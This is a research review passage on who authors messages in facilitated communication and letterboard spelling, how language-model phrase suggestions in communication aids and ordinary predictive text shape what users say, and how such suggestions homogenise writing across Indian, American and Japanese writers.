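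Some experimenters tried to deal with these problems. Wheeler and colleagues let users get to know the room, kept sessions short and gave breaks. Montee and colleagues (1995) used familiar pairs and ended sessions when a user seemed anxious, but still found that the facilitators controlled the typing. In a 1996 case study by Simon and colleagues, one person with moderate developmental delays passed no messages through FC but described the items with 100% accuracy by exchanging picture cards, so the person understood the task. To test the claim that users mainly need a steady arm, Edelson and colleagues (1998) replaced the facilitator with a mechanical support. None of the six autistic users could type with it.

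Anxiety or inexperience could explain why a user types nothing or types the wrong word, but not why the wrong word so often names the picture that only the facilitator has seen. The tests show that fluent typing through FC is not evidence that the user wrote the message, though they can't prove that no facilitated user has ever written a sentence of their own.

Defenders also cite the amount of research on their side. Heyworth and colleagues count more than 100 supportive peer-reviewed articles, a figure that *Augmentative and alternative communication in autism spectrum disorder* (2024) repeats. How strong this evidence is depends largely on what the articles measured. Hemsley and colleagues accept only experiments that control what each person knows, and they exclude analyses of finished texts. One such analysis, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions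 to text written with physical facilitation* (2023), argues from style that users contribute something. But a facilitator might well write differently for each person she helps, so differences in style are hard to interpret.

### Letterboards and eye movements

In newer methods such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, an assistant holds up a letterboard and prompts the user, who points to letters without being touched. The assistant can still influence the message by moving the board, leaning towards a letter or deciding when a word is finished. Practitioners nevertheless say the old experiments are irrelevant because these methods don't involve touch.

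Jaswal, Wayne and Golino put eye-tracking glasses on nine autistic people aged 14 to 26, all with at least two years' experience of using a letterboard. The same assistant read each person a text, asked 23 or 24 questions about it and held the board without touching the person. On average, 94% of the letters they pointed to were correct for the words they ended up spelling. The median time between letters within a word was just under a second. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second ahead. That percentage ranged from 32% for one person to 99% for another.

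The argument from these figures is that cueing would be too slow, because the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options for every letter, and the user would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. The users also paused longer between words than within them and were quicker with common letter pairs such as "nt" than with rare ones such as "tn". Fluent typists without autism show comparable patterns. Six of the nine users never looked at the assistant while spelling.

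This is better evidence than testimonials and makes it hard to believe that all nine users were passively touching whatever letter the assistant put under their finger. It is weaker evidence about who chose the messages. An assistant could steer a user who can spell without cueing every letter, because a user who has reached "sunfl" needs no help with the rest of "sunflower". The assistant could give cues only at the start of each word, where the pauses were longest. She had read the text and knew every question, so the study could not separate her knowledge from the user's. She also sometimes redirected users or said a word aloud before they had finished it. Jaswal and colleagues regard this as ordinary conversational help and limit their conclusion to experienced users like these.

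In *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a critic on the campaigning site calls the study highly flawed and insists that only a series of message-passing tests would settle the matter. The critic also attacks a 2024 study in which Jaswal's team looked for literacy skills in letterboard users. Jaswal replies on his lab's page *Jaswal et al. (2024)* that this later study was not about authenticity. He is right to separate literacy from authorship, since a person can know how to spell and still not be the author of a particular message.

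More recent projects have moved the letters into virtual reality, with a floating letterboard in 2024 and letter cubes in 2025. Nobody has to hold a virtual board, which could remove one source of cues. But *Can Jaswal's "LetterBoxes" substitute for letterboards?* objects that the cubes' designers responded partly to feedback that users had typed with facilitators. If the facilitators wrote that feedback, the designers were following the facilitators' wishes.

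The two sides still disagree about what to test. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people* (2026), Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues call for more research, but they do not want further message-passing studies, or a randomised trial at this stage. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026) reports on a new review by Schlosser's team, which found 5,856 studies mentioning the letterboard methods and none that adequately tested authorship. Jaswal objects that the review's criteria excluded eye-tracking, movement analysis and analysis of style. The result does depend partly on those criteria. It also doesn't show that the methods failed a test, and letterboards, unlike FC, have had very few tests of any kind. Researchers withdrew one message-passing study, whose abstract reported no evidence of authentic communication,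 before publication in 2018 after a mother who had acted as facilitator revoked her consent.

Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created the rapid prompting method, told the New York Times that she often sees parents guide the output. She also said that only about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained went on to write or type on their own. A helper can't be the source of what someone types alone, but these few cases don't establish who wrote the other people's messages. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the 2026 commentary, thinks some people may benefit and wants message-passing tests on enough people to identify them. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is running blinded tests now.

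### From facilitators to language models

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship*, compare facilitated communication with communication aids that use large language models. They use casuistry, a method of judging a new ethical case by its similarity to one that people have already judged. They argue that in both cases someone or something other than the user can supply the content while listeners attribute it to the user.

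They give two demonstrations with ChatGPT, neither of which involved an AAC user. In one, they typed a partner's small talk about the rain and a Friday pub crawl and let the model write every reply. The replies were cheerful and fitted the conversation, but contained nothing about the person supposedly speaking. In the other, they supplied a profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, and the model turned each item into a friendly opening line. The woman might hold all these opinions, but whoever wrote her profile might equally have guessed them, and the aid would present the guesses in her voice. They describe this risk as "communication with someone else's content".

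Griffiths and colleagues are particularly concerned about children who are still learning language. Such a child may not have a finished thought for a device to express. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist who asks a child open questions about a photograph and writes down each answer, starting with the word "nervous". A device that produced a complete adult sentence at that point could take away the child's chance to work out what they thought.

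They distinguish a user who understands a message and chooses it from one who doesn't, and they do not claim that every aid with a language model is "techno-FC". In FC, the facilitator may have made the movement that selects the letter, whereas someone who presses a switch to accept an AI's sentence has at least made the movement themselves. The finding that facilitators wrote nearly everything therefore doesn't apply to AI aids, except perhaps those that reply automatically.

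The comparison also fails because an investigator can check more when software makes the proposals. Nobody can list everything a facilitator knew, or rerun a past conversation with the same facilitator and no user. A developer can log everything that went into a software proposal, including the partner's speech, the stored profile and earlier messages, and then rerun the same version of the model on those inputs without the user. If it produces the same sentence, the user did no more than accept it. The sentence may still express what the user means. If a carer wrote the profile, the log will show which phrases came from it but not whether the user agrees with them.

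### A message-passing test for an AI aid

This design and its numbers are invented for illustration. An AAC user watches one of eight short film clips alone. A conversation partner who doesn't know which clip it was asks what happened in it. The aid suggests sentences, and the user can accept or decline each one, or ask for others. The tester gives the aid a description of the same clip in a third of the trials, a description of a different clip in another third, and no description in the rest. Judges who don't know which clip the user watched or what the aid was given then match each message to one of the eight clips or to none.

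| What the aid receives | Trials | Messages about the user's clip | Messages about the aid's clip only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip | 24 | 22 | – | 2 |
| No description | 24 | 17 | – | 7 |
| Different clip | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The first row looks impressive but doesn't show who supplied the content. The last row is the most informative. If the user had no influence on the messages, they would match the user's clip no more than three or four times in 24 on average, so 12 matches suggest that the user is conveying information. But in nine trials the user accepted a sentence about a film they had not seen, and in ordinary use those nine would count towards the aid's acceptance rate.

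A user might also fail because they forgot the clip. To check this, the tester turns the AI off after each trial, shows the user eight still images, and asks them to use their usual switch to pick the one from the clip they saw. If the user picks correctly after accepting a sentence about a different clip, they remembered what they saw, so the problem lies in the suggestions or in how the user responded to them.

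The tester can also rerun each conversation 1,000 times, replacing the user's clicks with random ones. If 400 of the runs end in a message with the same content as the user's, the user's clicks narrowed the outcome by only log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits. If only one run does, they narrowed it by about 10 bits. This measures how much the clicks changed the message, but the tester still needs the film clips to check whether they changed it in the way the user intended.

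Film clips test messages about facts, but many of the messages people care about express opinions. To test those, the user could spell a one-word opinion of each clip, letter by letter and without predictions, before the tester switches on the aid. The tester would then give the aid a profile that implies the opposite taste. If the user spells "boring" and ten minutes later accepts "I really enjoyed it", the tester has a record of what the user thought before the aid suggested anything.

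## AI phrase suggestions in communication aids

Some text-based communication aids produce two words a minute. At that speed, "I'll come, but only for an hour" takes three and a half minutes to write, compared with less than three seconds to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute. Other methods are faster but still much slower than speech. People who type by looking at letters on a screen usually write fewer than ten words a minute, according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024). A brain implant that decodes attempted finger movements has reached 22 words a minute, according to *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*.

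Many users cope by writing messages in advance. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices, some of whom needed up to seven minutes to answer a question. Before meetings they stored phrases and rehearsed how the synthetic voice would pronounce them. One participant found preparation a struggle and asked how anyone could know what the other people would say. Stored phrases are the user's own words, but the user has to write them before knowing how the conversation will go.

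AI suggestions appear during the conversation and can take into account what the partner has just said, but the system supplies some or all of the words. Some systems expand input from the user, such as the first letter of each word. Others use the conversation so far to suggest a whole reply before the user has written anything.

### From initials to a sentence

SpeakFaster, which Cai and colleagues built at Google, lets a user enter a sentence by typing the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user types "ishpitb". After each letter, a language model uses the letters typed so far and the earlier turns of the conversation to list the five sentences it rates most likely. If the right one is there, the user clicks the button beside it and the device speaks it.

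If the closest suggested sentence is "I saw him play in the backyard", the user can click "backyard" and choose from other words that begin with b. If nothing on the list is close, the user spells out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model generates a new list. In the worst case the user spells every word, so any sentence remains possible.

Typing seven initials could convey up to 33 bits of information, since seven letters can form about 8 billion combinations. The real figure is lower because some letters are much more common than others. By comparison, someone who chooses one of five ready-made replies, or none of them, conveys at most 2.6 bits.

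In the earlier invitation example, a user who can only accept or reject a suggestion might settle for "I'd love to come" when they mean "I'll come, but only for an hour". With SpeakFaster, they would type the initials "ic,bofah", and a suggested sentence would have to match all of them, so the time limit is much harder to lose. But different messages can have the same initials. SpeakFaster shortens a contraction to a single letter, so "I can come" and "I can't come" are both "icc". Differences in emphasis can disappear too, since "I'd love to come" and "I'd like to come" are both "iltc".

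Other systems, such as KWickChat, need only a few keywords to build a sentence. KWickChat cuts keystrokes by about 71%, according to *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). The keywords "come" and "hour" would fit "I'll come for an hour" and "I'll come in an hour" equally well.

### What SpeakFaster saved and where it failed

In simulations with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for a conventional predictive keyboard. When the model could use the earlier conversation, including the partner's words, the user needed to type only the initials for about two-thirds of the test sentences. Initials were enough for only about half as many sentences when the model lacked that context.

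Cai and colleagues then tested the system with two men with ALS who typed with their eyes and could spell out anything the model failed to suggest. In the laboratory, one copied scripted lines at 6.5 words a minute, up from 4.1 with his usual keyboard. When he composed his own replies, his speed rose from 4.4 to 6.4, but there were too few replies to rule out chance. The other man averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases he composed in test dialogues with an experimenter, compared with 8.1 in six months of everyday conversation. That comparison is less reliable because the settings differed.

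Nineteen people without disabilities also tried SpeakFaster by touch on a phone. On average, they were 13% faster with scripted lines but 10% slower with their own. They made far fewer keystrokes, but the time they spent reading suggestions offset the time saved. Suggestions help more when someone types by gaze. The man in the laboratory needed about four or five seconds for each keypress, so he saved time overall even though he took about 13 seconds to choose a sentence when copying and 21 seconds when composing.

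Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the communication-aid company AssistiveWare, similarly expect language models to help mainly people with significant motor disabilities who are fully literate, because these users can replace the effort of typing with the effort of checking. But the message may be less faithful to what the user meant if they rush the checking because a partner is waiting, since reading the options is their main chance to catch a wrong word.

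SpeakFaster did worse when people wrote their own messages. When the man in the laboratory asked for alternatives to a wrong word, he found the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted lines but only 21% of the time in his own. He also seems to have sometimes overlooked the right word when it was listed. The system handled sentences of up to ten words, and researchers asked participants to leave personal information out of the free conversations. This request probably excluded some of the material a general model predicts worst, such as friends' names and private jokes.

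Two-thirds of his own replies needed only the initials. This figure measures how often he accepted a suggestion, so it may include sentences that were slightly off but not worth another twenty seconds to correct.

### Replies from a word or two

An early study of language models in AAC gave users less control over wording. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions for extending a short reply, answering a question about their lives, and asking for help. They typed a brief input and chose from several full sentences. For the questions about their lives, the model used a paragraph of background that the user could supply.

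In one example, the partner asks how it's going and the user types "OK". The system offers "It's going pretty OK", "I'm doing well, thanks", "I'm pretty good" and "Not bad, how are you". Only the first stays close to what the user typed. Two of the others are more cheerful, and the last adds a question the user may not want to ask. Someone having a mediocre day could easily pick "I'm doing well, thanks" because it is polite and already on the screen.

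Users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) in the study thought AI phrase suggestions could save them time and effort, and they particularly liked the help with requests. Requests suit this approach because the user soon finds out whether the helper understood. Participants also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. According to the University of Maryland's *Valencia explores how large language models can accommodate people with disabilities*, some suggestions were too formal and hid the user's personality. Valencia says there that AAC users "take pride in the authorship of their words". The study is good evidence of what these users wanted, but it did not measure how often the sentences they chose matched what they had meant.

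### Jokes, where a late reply is useless

Timing matters more in a joke than in most messages. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AAC users about humour. Four cared more about expressing themselves well than about timing, while three cared more about timing. Six agreed that the moment for a joke passes quickly and that they were always falling behind.

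Five of the seven participants then tried four interfaces while chatting with a researcher about things like a costume shop or a pizza order. Each interface transcribed the conversation and used the transcript to suggest jokes. Participants could also leave the joke mode and type whatever they wanted.

| Interface | What the user does | What the system offers | Ratings for timing | Ratings for matching the user's intention |
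|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context Bubble Selection | Picks parts of the transcript, then keywords | Three jokes, which the user can edit | 4 positive, 1 neutral | 3 positive, the best of the four |
| Keywords | Picks from six keywords | One joke, which the user can edit | 3 positive, 1 neutral | 3 negative |
| Wizard | Picks keywords, then associations | Three jokes, spoken as soon as the user picks one | 2 negative, 1 neutral | Second best |
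| Full-auto | Nothing, or asks for another joke | One joke, which the user can edit | 3 positive, 1 neutral | 1 somewhat negative |

Weinberg and colleagues conclude that when timing is critical, AAC users are willing to trade agency for speed. Their main evidence is the popularity of the Full-auto interface, which three of the four people who rated it found effective. One of them called it the best interface so far because it was simple. In earlier research, by contrast, AAC users were under less time pressure and hesitated to leave decisions to AI.

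Participants' use of Full-auto supports a narrower conclusion. One participant ran out of time and never tried it, and another typed all his own comments, perhaps because his gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. A third asked for a new joke at least 24 times, used three suggestions after editing them, and otherwise wrote their own. A fourth also made small edits. Only one participant, a woman, used the first joke she saw without changing it, and she did so twice. A researcher was operating the screen for her, so every extra step would have been harder for her than for the others.

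Context Bubble Selection, which gave users considerable control, was rated best for both timing and matching users' intentions, so control and good timing can go together. But participants also rated it the least helpful for producing jokes. Two participants, one using a joystick and the other eye gaze, had trouble scrolling through the transcript, and the feature does little to protect authorship for people who cannot operate it.

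The woman who used the jokes unchanged gave up some control over the opinions she expressed. When the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let Full-auto answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth" and "strangely delicious". The joke also states an opinion, and in a conversation about ordering pizza, the partner might take it as her order. Asked later how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it".

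### Taking part of a suggestion

Tobias Weinberg, the joke study's lead author, has used AAC for more than a decade. In *I, Robot?*, he tested on himself whether a model trained on his own words would do better. He types on a phone with a full keyboard and usually shows people the screen. For seven months, an app stored all 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversation. He and his colleagues trained a language model on most of these, and he used it every day for three months.

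The model offered a continuation of up to 55 words after nearly every word he typed. He could ignore it and keep typing, or tap a word to accept everything up to that point. Suppose it offered "I'd love to come, and I can bring dessert" to someone who could stay for only an hour and didn't plan to bring dessert. That person could accept the first four words and type the time limit themselves. If they could only accept or reject the whole suggestion, they would have to promise dessert or give up the useful half of the sentence.

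Partial acceptance also gives the system more information about what the user means. The dessert sentence has nine words, so the user can stop after any of them or decline the whole sentence. These ten outcomes can carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. But the user can cut words only from the end, so if the third word is wrong, they have to stop after the second or repair the text afterwards. Repairing it is easy on a phone keyboard, but someone who scans with a switch may need several more selections.

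Weinberg accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%, most often taking a single word. In 39 of the 153 messages, he accepted only some of the suggested words. Without partial acceptance, he would have had to accept words he didn't want or reject the whole suggestion. In the other 114, he accepted all the words, which the paper treats as a sign that the suggestions closely matched what he meant.

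His diary gives a reason to be careful with that figure. While he was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". This was accurate and he accepted it, though he had not initially intended to say it. A log would record a perfect match even though the model had supplied the extra content.

### How the model influenced what he said

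Logging his conversations changed what Weinberg said even before there was a model. Within two weeks, he was swearing less and avoiding some of his darker jokes. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour because he didn't want a record of it. He and his colleagues then removed another 269 messages with a filter for offensive language, partly because he didn't trust the model to swear at the right moment. As a result, the model was trained on messages that were politer than his usual ones.

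During the three months of use, he noticed that the model's suggestions steered conversations towards familiar vocabulary and topics. Many were about work, even when he was talking about something else. The model was most useful when he explained his research. On one subway ride, he delayed his answer to a new acquaintance until the phone had a signal again, because he knew the model could produce a polished summary. When he helped a friend debug code, the model was useless in 66 of 68 messages.

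The suggestions may have influenced Weinberg more than the low acceptance rate indicates. He saw a continuation after almost every word, and he reports that on routine days some of these brought in ideas he had not been trying to introduce. A log of accepted words would miss any idea he took from a suggestion and then typed himself.

The study's only participant was also unusually well placed to resist the model's suggestions. He had helped build the model and typed about 31 words a minute without it, so he lost very little by ignoring a suggestion. Someone who writes two words a minute has much more to gain from accepting the same suggestion, but the study can't show how often slower writers would do so.

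### When listeners credit the AI

A person who uses AI suggestions also risks losing credit for words that are entirely their own. One of Weinberg's friends told him they had been "always thinking if you or AI is talking to me" since he started using the app. Yet he had accepted nothing from the model in nearly 98% of his messages.

Even a perceptive listener would make this mistake often. Suppose the friend could correctly identify nine in ten messages with AI text and nine in ten without it. Over all 6,564 messages, the friend would catch about 138 of the 153 that contained accepted suggestions, but would also wrongly suspect about 641 of the others. More than four in five of the suspected messages would contain nothing from the model.

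Weinberg shows people his screen, so they could read suggestions before he had accepted or rejected them, and some people mistook the suggestions for his own words. The model sometimes suggested phrases about his religious background in conversations that had nothing to do with religion. He could keep these phrases out of his message by rejecting them, but the other person might already have read them.

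Zisk and Niemeijer distinguish actual inauthenticity, where a model produces something the user didn't mean, from presumptions of inauthenticity. AAC users faced such presumptions long before language models, because people often assume that someone else is the source of an AAC user's words. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AAC users worried that if they relied on AI text, partners would think they were unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort. Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features could make partners wrongly believe that the AI controls the message.

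A listener cannot tell from a synthetic voice whether a person or an AI chose the words. Beneteau and colleagues point out that people who use speech-generating devices enter the exact words the device speaks, whereas an AI agent produces its own. Someone who has learned to associate synthetic voices with AI may therefore doubt a sentence that its author spent five minutes typing.

Listeners can trust too much or too little of what a user says through her communication aid. They may take a suggested opinion about pizza as her own, or dismiss a complaint about her care that she spelled letter by letter. A message-passing test could show that a particular user can get information across with a particular aid, but requiring AAC users to pass one before anyone believes them would put a burden on them that other speakers don't face.

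### Measuring whether the message was faithful

Word error rate, a standard measure of accuracy, can score a sentence that reverses the user's meaning better than one that preserves it. The rate is the number of words someone would have to change, add or remove to recover the intended text, divided by the number of words in that text. If a user means "I can't come" and the device produces "I can come", one word in three is wrong, so the error rate is 33%. If the user means "I'd love to come" and the device produces "I'd be delighted to come", the rate is 50%, because one word has changed and another is extra.

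Frisch and colleagues suggest using language models to judge whether the user's meaning is preserved. That would handle this example, but it still requires a record of what the user meant. Frisch and colleagues also propose several other measures, so far without results from AAC users.

One approach is to track how often users correct a suggestion and how often they accept one that is merely close enough. The correction rate by itself is ambiguous because it is the share of suggestions that contain an error multiplied by the share of those errors that users fix. A rate of 10% could mean that one suggestion in ten is wrong and users fix them all, or that half are wrong and users fix one in five.

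The second possibility is realistic when corrections are slow. The man who tested SpeakFaster in the laboratory needed two clicks to reach the list of replacement words and then five to seven seconds to choose one. An aid could lower its correction rate by making corrections harder. Researchers could check for this by asking users to reread a sample of their messages later, when no partner is waiting, and make any changes they like. If users make many more changes than they did in conversation, time pressure probably kept them from correcting errors.

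In the log reviews mentioned earlier, users would rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much agency they kept in writing it. Weinberg's diary shows that this can work, since he identified a clause he had accepted but not planned. But Wu's swap experiment suggests that some people will defend sentences they never chose. A researcher could measure this by mixing in a few suggestions that the user had rejected. If users rate those as highly as the messages they sent, the ratings are weak evidence of what they meant.

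Logs may also be incomplete because people may keep their most private or least polite messages out of them, as Weinberg did when he moved his complaint about the neighbour to a different app. A model that suggests polite wording may handle these messages worst. Users would need a way to report that such messages existed without revealing their contents.

Rare words provide a more direct test. Frisch and colleagues suggest asking people to copy phrases that contain them, as the people who tested Nomon did, or to write something they think the system will handle poorly. Names, acronyms and passwords would all be suitable. This shows whether a user can still say something the model doesn't predict. Zisk and Niemeijer consider such messages a particular weakness of language models, and note that AAC users tend to have distinctive vocabularies.

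A message can also be improbable even when every word in it is common. To test how suggestions affect such messages, a researcher could privately ask users to turn down an invitation that their conversation partner clearly expects them to accept, and count how many of the finished messages still decline the invitation.

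## Ordinary predictive text and suggested replies

Most people encounter AI suggestions when a phone keyboard offers the next word or an email program offers a short reply. Unlike tools built to favour an opinion, these are meant only to save typing. But they save the most typing by guessing the most common wording, so they can still change what people write. All participants in the experiments below could ignore the suggestions and type whatever they liked.

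### How prediction favours common wording

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and a keyboard shows usually the top three. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020) that the suggestions are therefore "by construction" the most predictable words in their context.

Suppose 1,000 people are finishing the sentence "My favourite food is". Eighty would write "pizza", and the other 920 would name hundreds of other dishes, each less often than pizza. A system that must show everyone the same word will be right most often if it shows "pizza", even though that is wrong for 92% of them. If one in twenty of the 920 accepts "pizza" because it is close enough, another 46 people write it and its share rises from 8% to 12.6%. A model later trained on these texts will start from the higher share.

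This is a pull towards the most common item in the training data, though people often call it a pull towards the average. Pizza is the favourite of 8% of these people but gets all of the suggestions. Context weakens the pull, so biryani becomes much more likely once someone has typed "My favourite food is Malabar". But the user has to supply that context, so the model's defaults matter most at the beginning.

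Suggested replies extend predictive text to whole messages. They made up about 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023).

### Early experiments on tone and detail

A predictive text system can acquire a slant that nobody intended. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) trained a phrase-suggestion system on restaurant reviews, with equal numbers from each star rating so that positive reviews would not outnumber negative ones. They compared its suggestions with what reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, human judges found the suggestion more positive than the reviewer's words in 164 of 263 cases. The slant was weaker in mid-sentence, and single-word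 suggestions had no clear slant.

They then skewed the suggestions to see whether tone affects writers. Thirty-eight people each wrote four reviews of places they had visited, two with more positive suggestions and two with less positive ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reviews averaged 1.22 for positive content with the more positive suggestions and 0.98 with the less positive ones. That gap is about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star. Negative content did not change significantly, but even the less positive suggestions were slightly positive on average, so the experiment could not show what negative suggestions would do.

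The 2020 experiment tested single-word suggestions with no deliberate slant. On a touchscreen keyboard, 109 people wrote 1,308 photo captions, sometimes with three suggested words and sometimes with none. Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the system would have listed it before the writer typed its first letter. Captions written without suggestions averaged 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, 5.5 of them unpredictable.

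Two things could explain the missing words. Someone who would have written "hitter" might settle for the suggested "man". Someone about to write "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested after typing "a", tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered at least one chance to skip a word in this way, but this figure doesn't show how often people actually skipped one.

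People wrote the longest captions when they had no suggestions and had to type every letter, so a wish to save effort doesn't fully explain the result. The keyboard's model also received no information about the photograph, so its suggestions were based on which words usually appear in captions, not on details such as the colour of the court.

Hohenstein and colleagues studied suggestions for whole replies. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text, and each person was randomly assigned to get Google's suggested replies or none. Those who got suggestions sent about 10% more messages per minute. People whose partners used more suggested replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partners of using suggested replies rated them as less cooperative, and these suspicions matched actual use only loosely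 (a correlation of 0.22). The link between suspicion and lower ratings is correlational, so disliking a partner may have caused some of the suspicion.

In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did. Google's replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. When the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences nearly disappeared. The change in tone therefore came mostly from the suggestions people accepted, with little sign that it spread to what they typed themselves. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues with a similar result.

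### Indian and American writers

A model's most common answer may be common in one country but unusual in another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how this affects writers in a country where the answer is unusual. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

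About half the participants wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they paused for a tenth of a second. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival, although the researchers had not asked it for American suggestions.

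| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| People writing without / with suggestions | 24 / 36 | 29 / 29 |
| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate in an average task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the finished text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

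The difference in time saved between Indian and American participants was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because their total writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted was higher. Indian participants were slower to begin with and accepted more suggestions, and both would lower their score on this measure even if each suggestion saved them just as much time.

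The evidence for a shift in style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and measured how closely the lists matched. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The reported statistical certainty is too high because the test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, though they come from only 118 people.

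The rise in similarity could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both wrote more like GPT-4o. To tell these apart, the researchers compared essays written with suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions made Indian writers' essays more like unaided American essays (an effect size of 0.22), and made American writers' essays more like unaided Indian essays by a smaller amount (0.12). Both effects are small. Suggestions also made essays within each country more alike, by similar amounts, so part of the change is towards the model's stock phrasing.

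Another test used software to predict a writer's country from an essay's embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for unaided essays to 83.5% for aided ones. For the leave emails, which don't mention festivals or film stars that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of what distinguished the two countries' emails. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

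Essays written with suggestions seem to have lost some cultural detail. One Indian participant, writing unaided about biryani, described cooking it in Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices". Unaided essays about Diwali mentioned worship of the goddess Lakshmi, while aided ones tended to dwell on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The two biryani essays are by different people, so the second writer might have left out such details even without suggestions.

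There is less evidence that suggestions changed which things people chose. Three aided Indian writers named sushi as their favourite food, and no unaided ones did. Christmas was chosen by almost the same proportion of unaided Indian writers (3 out of 24) and aided ones (5 out of 36). Many participants typed past the first suggestion, and none of the Indian writers wrote about the first celebrity the system offered.

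Suggestions also made Indian writers' vocabulary more varied, bringing it up to the American level. A person's vocabulary can therefore become more varied even as their writing becomes more like everyone else's. *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021) reports both effects in captions that people wrote with a model's help.

### What later studies support

Changes in text length can badly distort measures of similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined apparent signs that online writing had become more uniform since ChatGPT. On two technical question-and-answer sites, measured similarity between answers had jumped after November 2022. The jump remained when they replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real trend in content. Answers had become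 longer, and some embeddings make longer texts look more alike.

This problem probably does not affect Agarwal and colleagues' result. Their essays were of similar length in all groups, and Liu and Shu found no serious risk in studies that compare groups at a single time using the same kind of embeddings as Agarwal and colleagues. Liu and Shu also re-analysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some short-story writers received an idea from an AI, and confirmed that those writers' stories were more alike. There is therefore much better evidence that suggestions make writing more uniform in controlled experiments than across the internet as a whole.

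In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Indian–American study, giving adapted versions of its tasks to 149 Indians and Americans. Indians again relied more on suggestions. Showing people a chart of the AI's supposed values beforehand reduced reliance by 20% on average. But everyone in the experiment received suggestions, so it could not test whether suggestions made Indian writing more Western.

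Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, found that AI drafts can also shift people's writing in the other direction. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a boss in their own language, first unaided and then with complete drafts that they could edit or discard. One draft was direct and the other was deferential, with many apologies. Unaided, the Japanese employees used more apologies and polite request forms than the Americans. The direct draft reduced these markers in the Japanese emails by 3.7 per 100 words, and the deferential draft increased them in the American emails by 4.9. Drafts in a group's usual style had little effect.

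The researchers had picked strongly contrasting drafts, and on average at least 87% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. People who keep that much of a draft will end up close to its style, so those who start furthest away will move furthest. This could explain the result even if nobody was especially susceptible to foreign styles. The result also suggests that Western influence depends on what the model produces by default, which varies with language. All three models that Sakai and colleagues tested wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese. The Indian participants in the earlier study wrote in English, which may have made American defaults more likely.

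### When a common phrase replaces something

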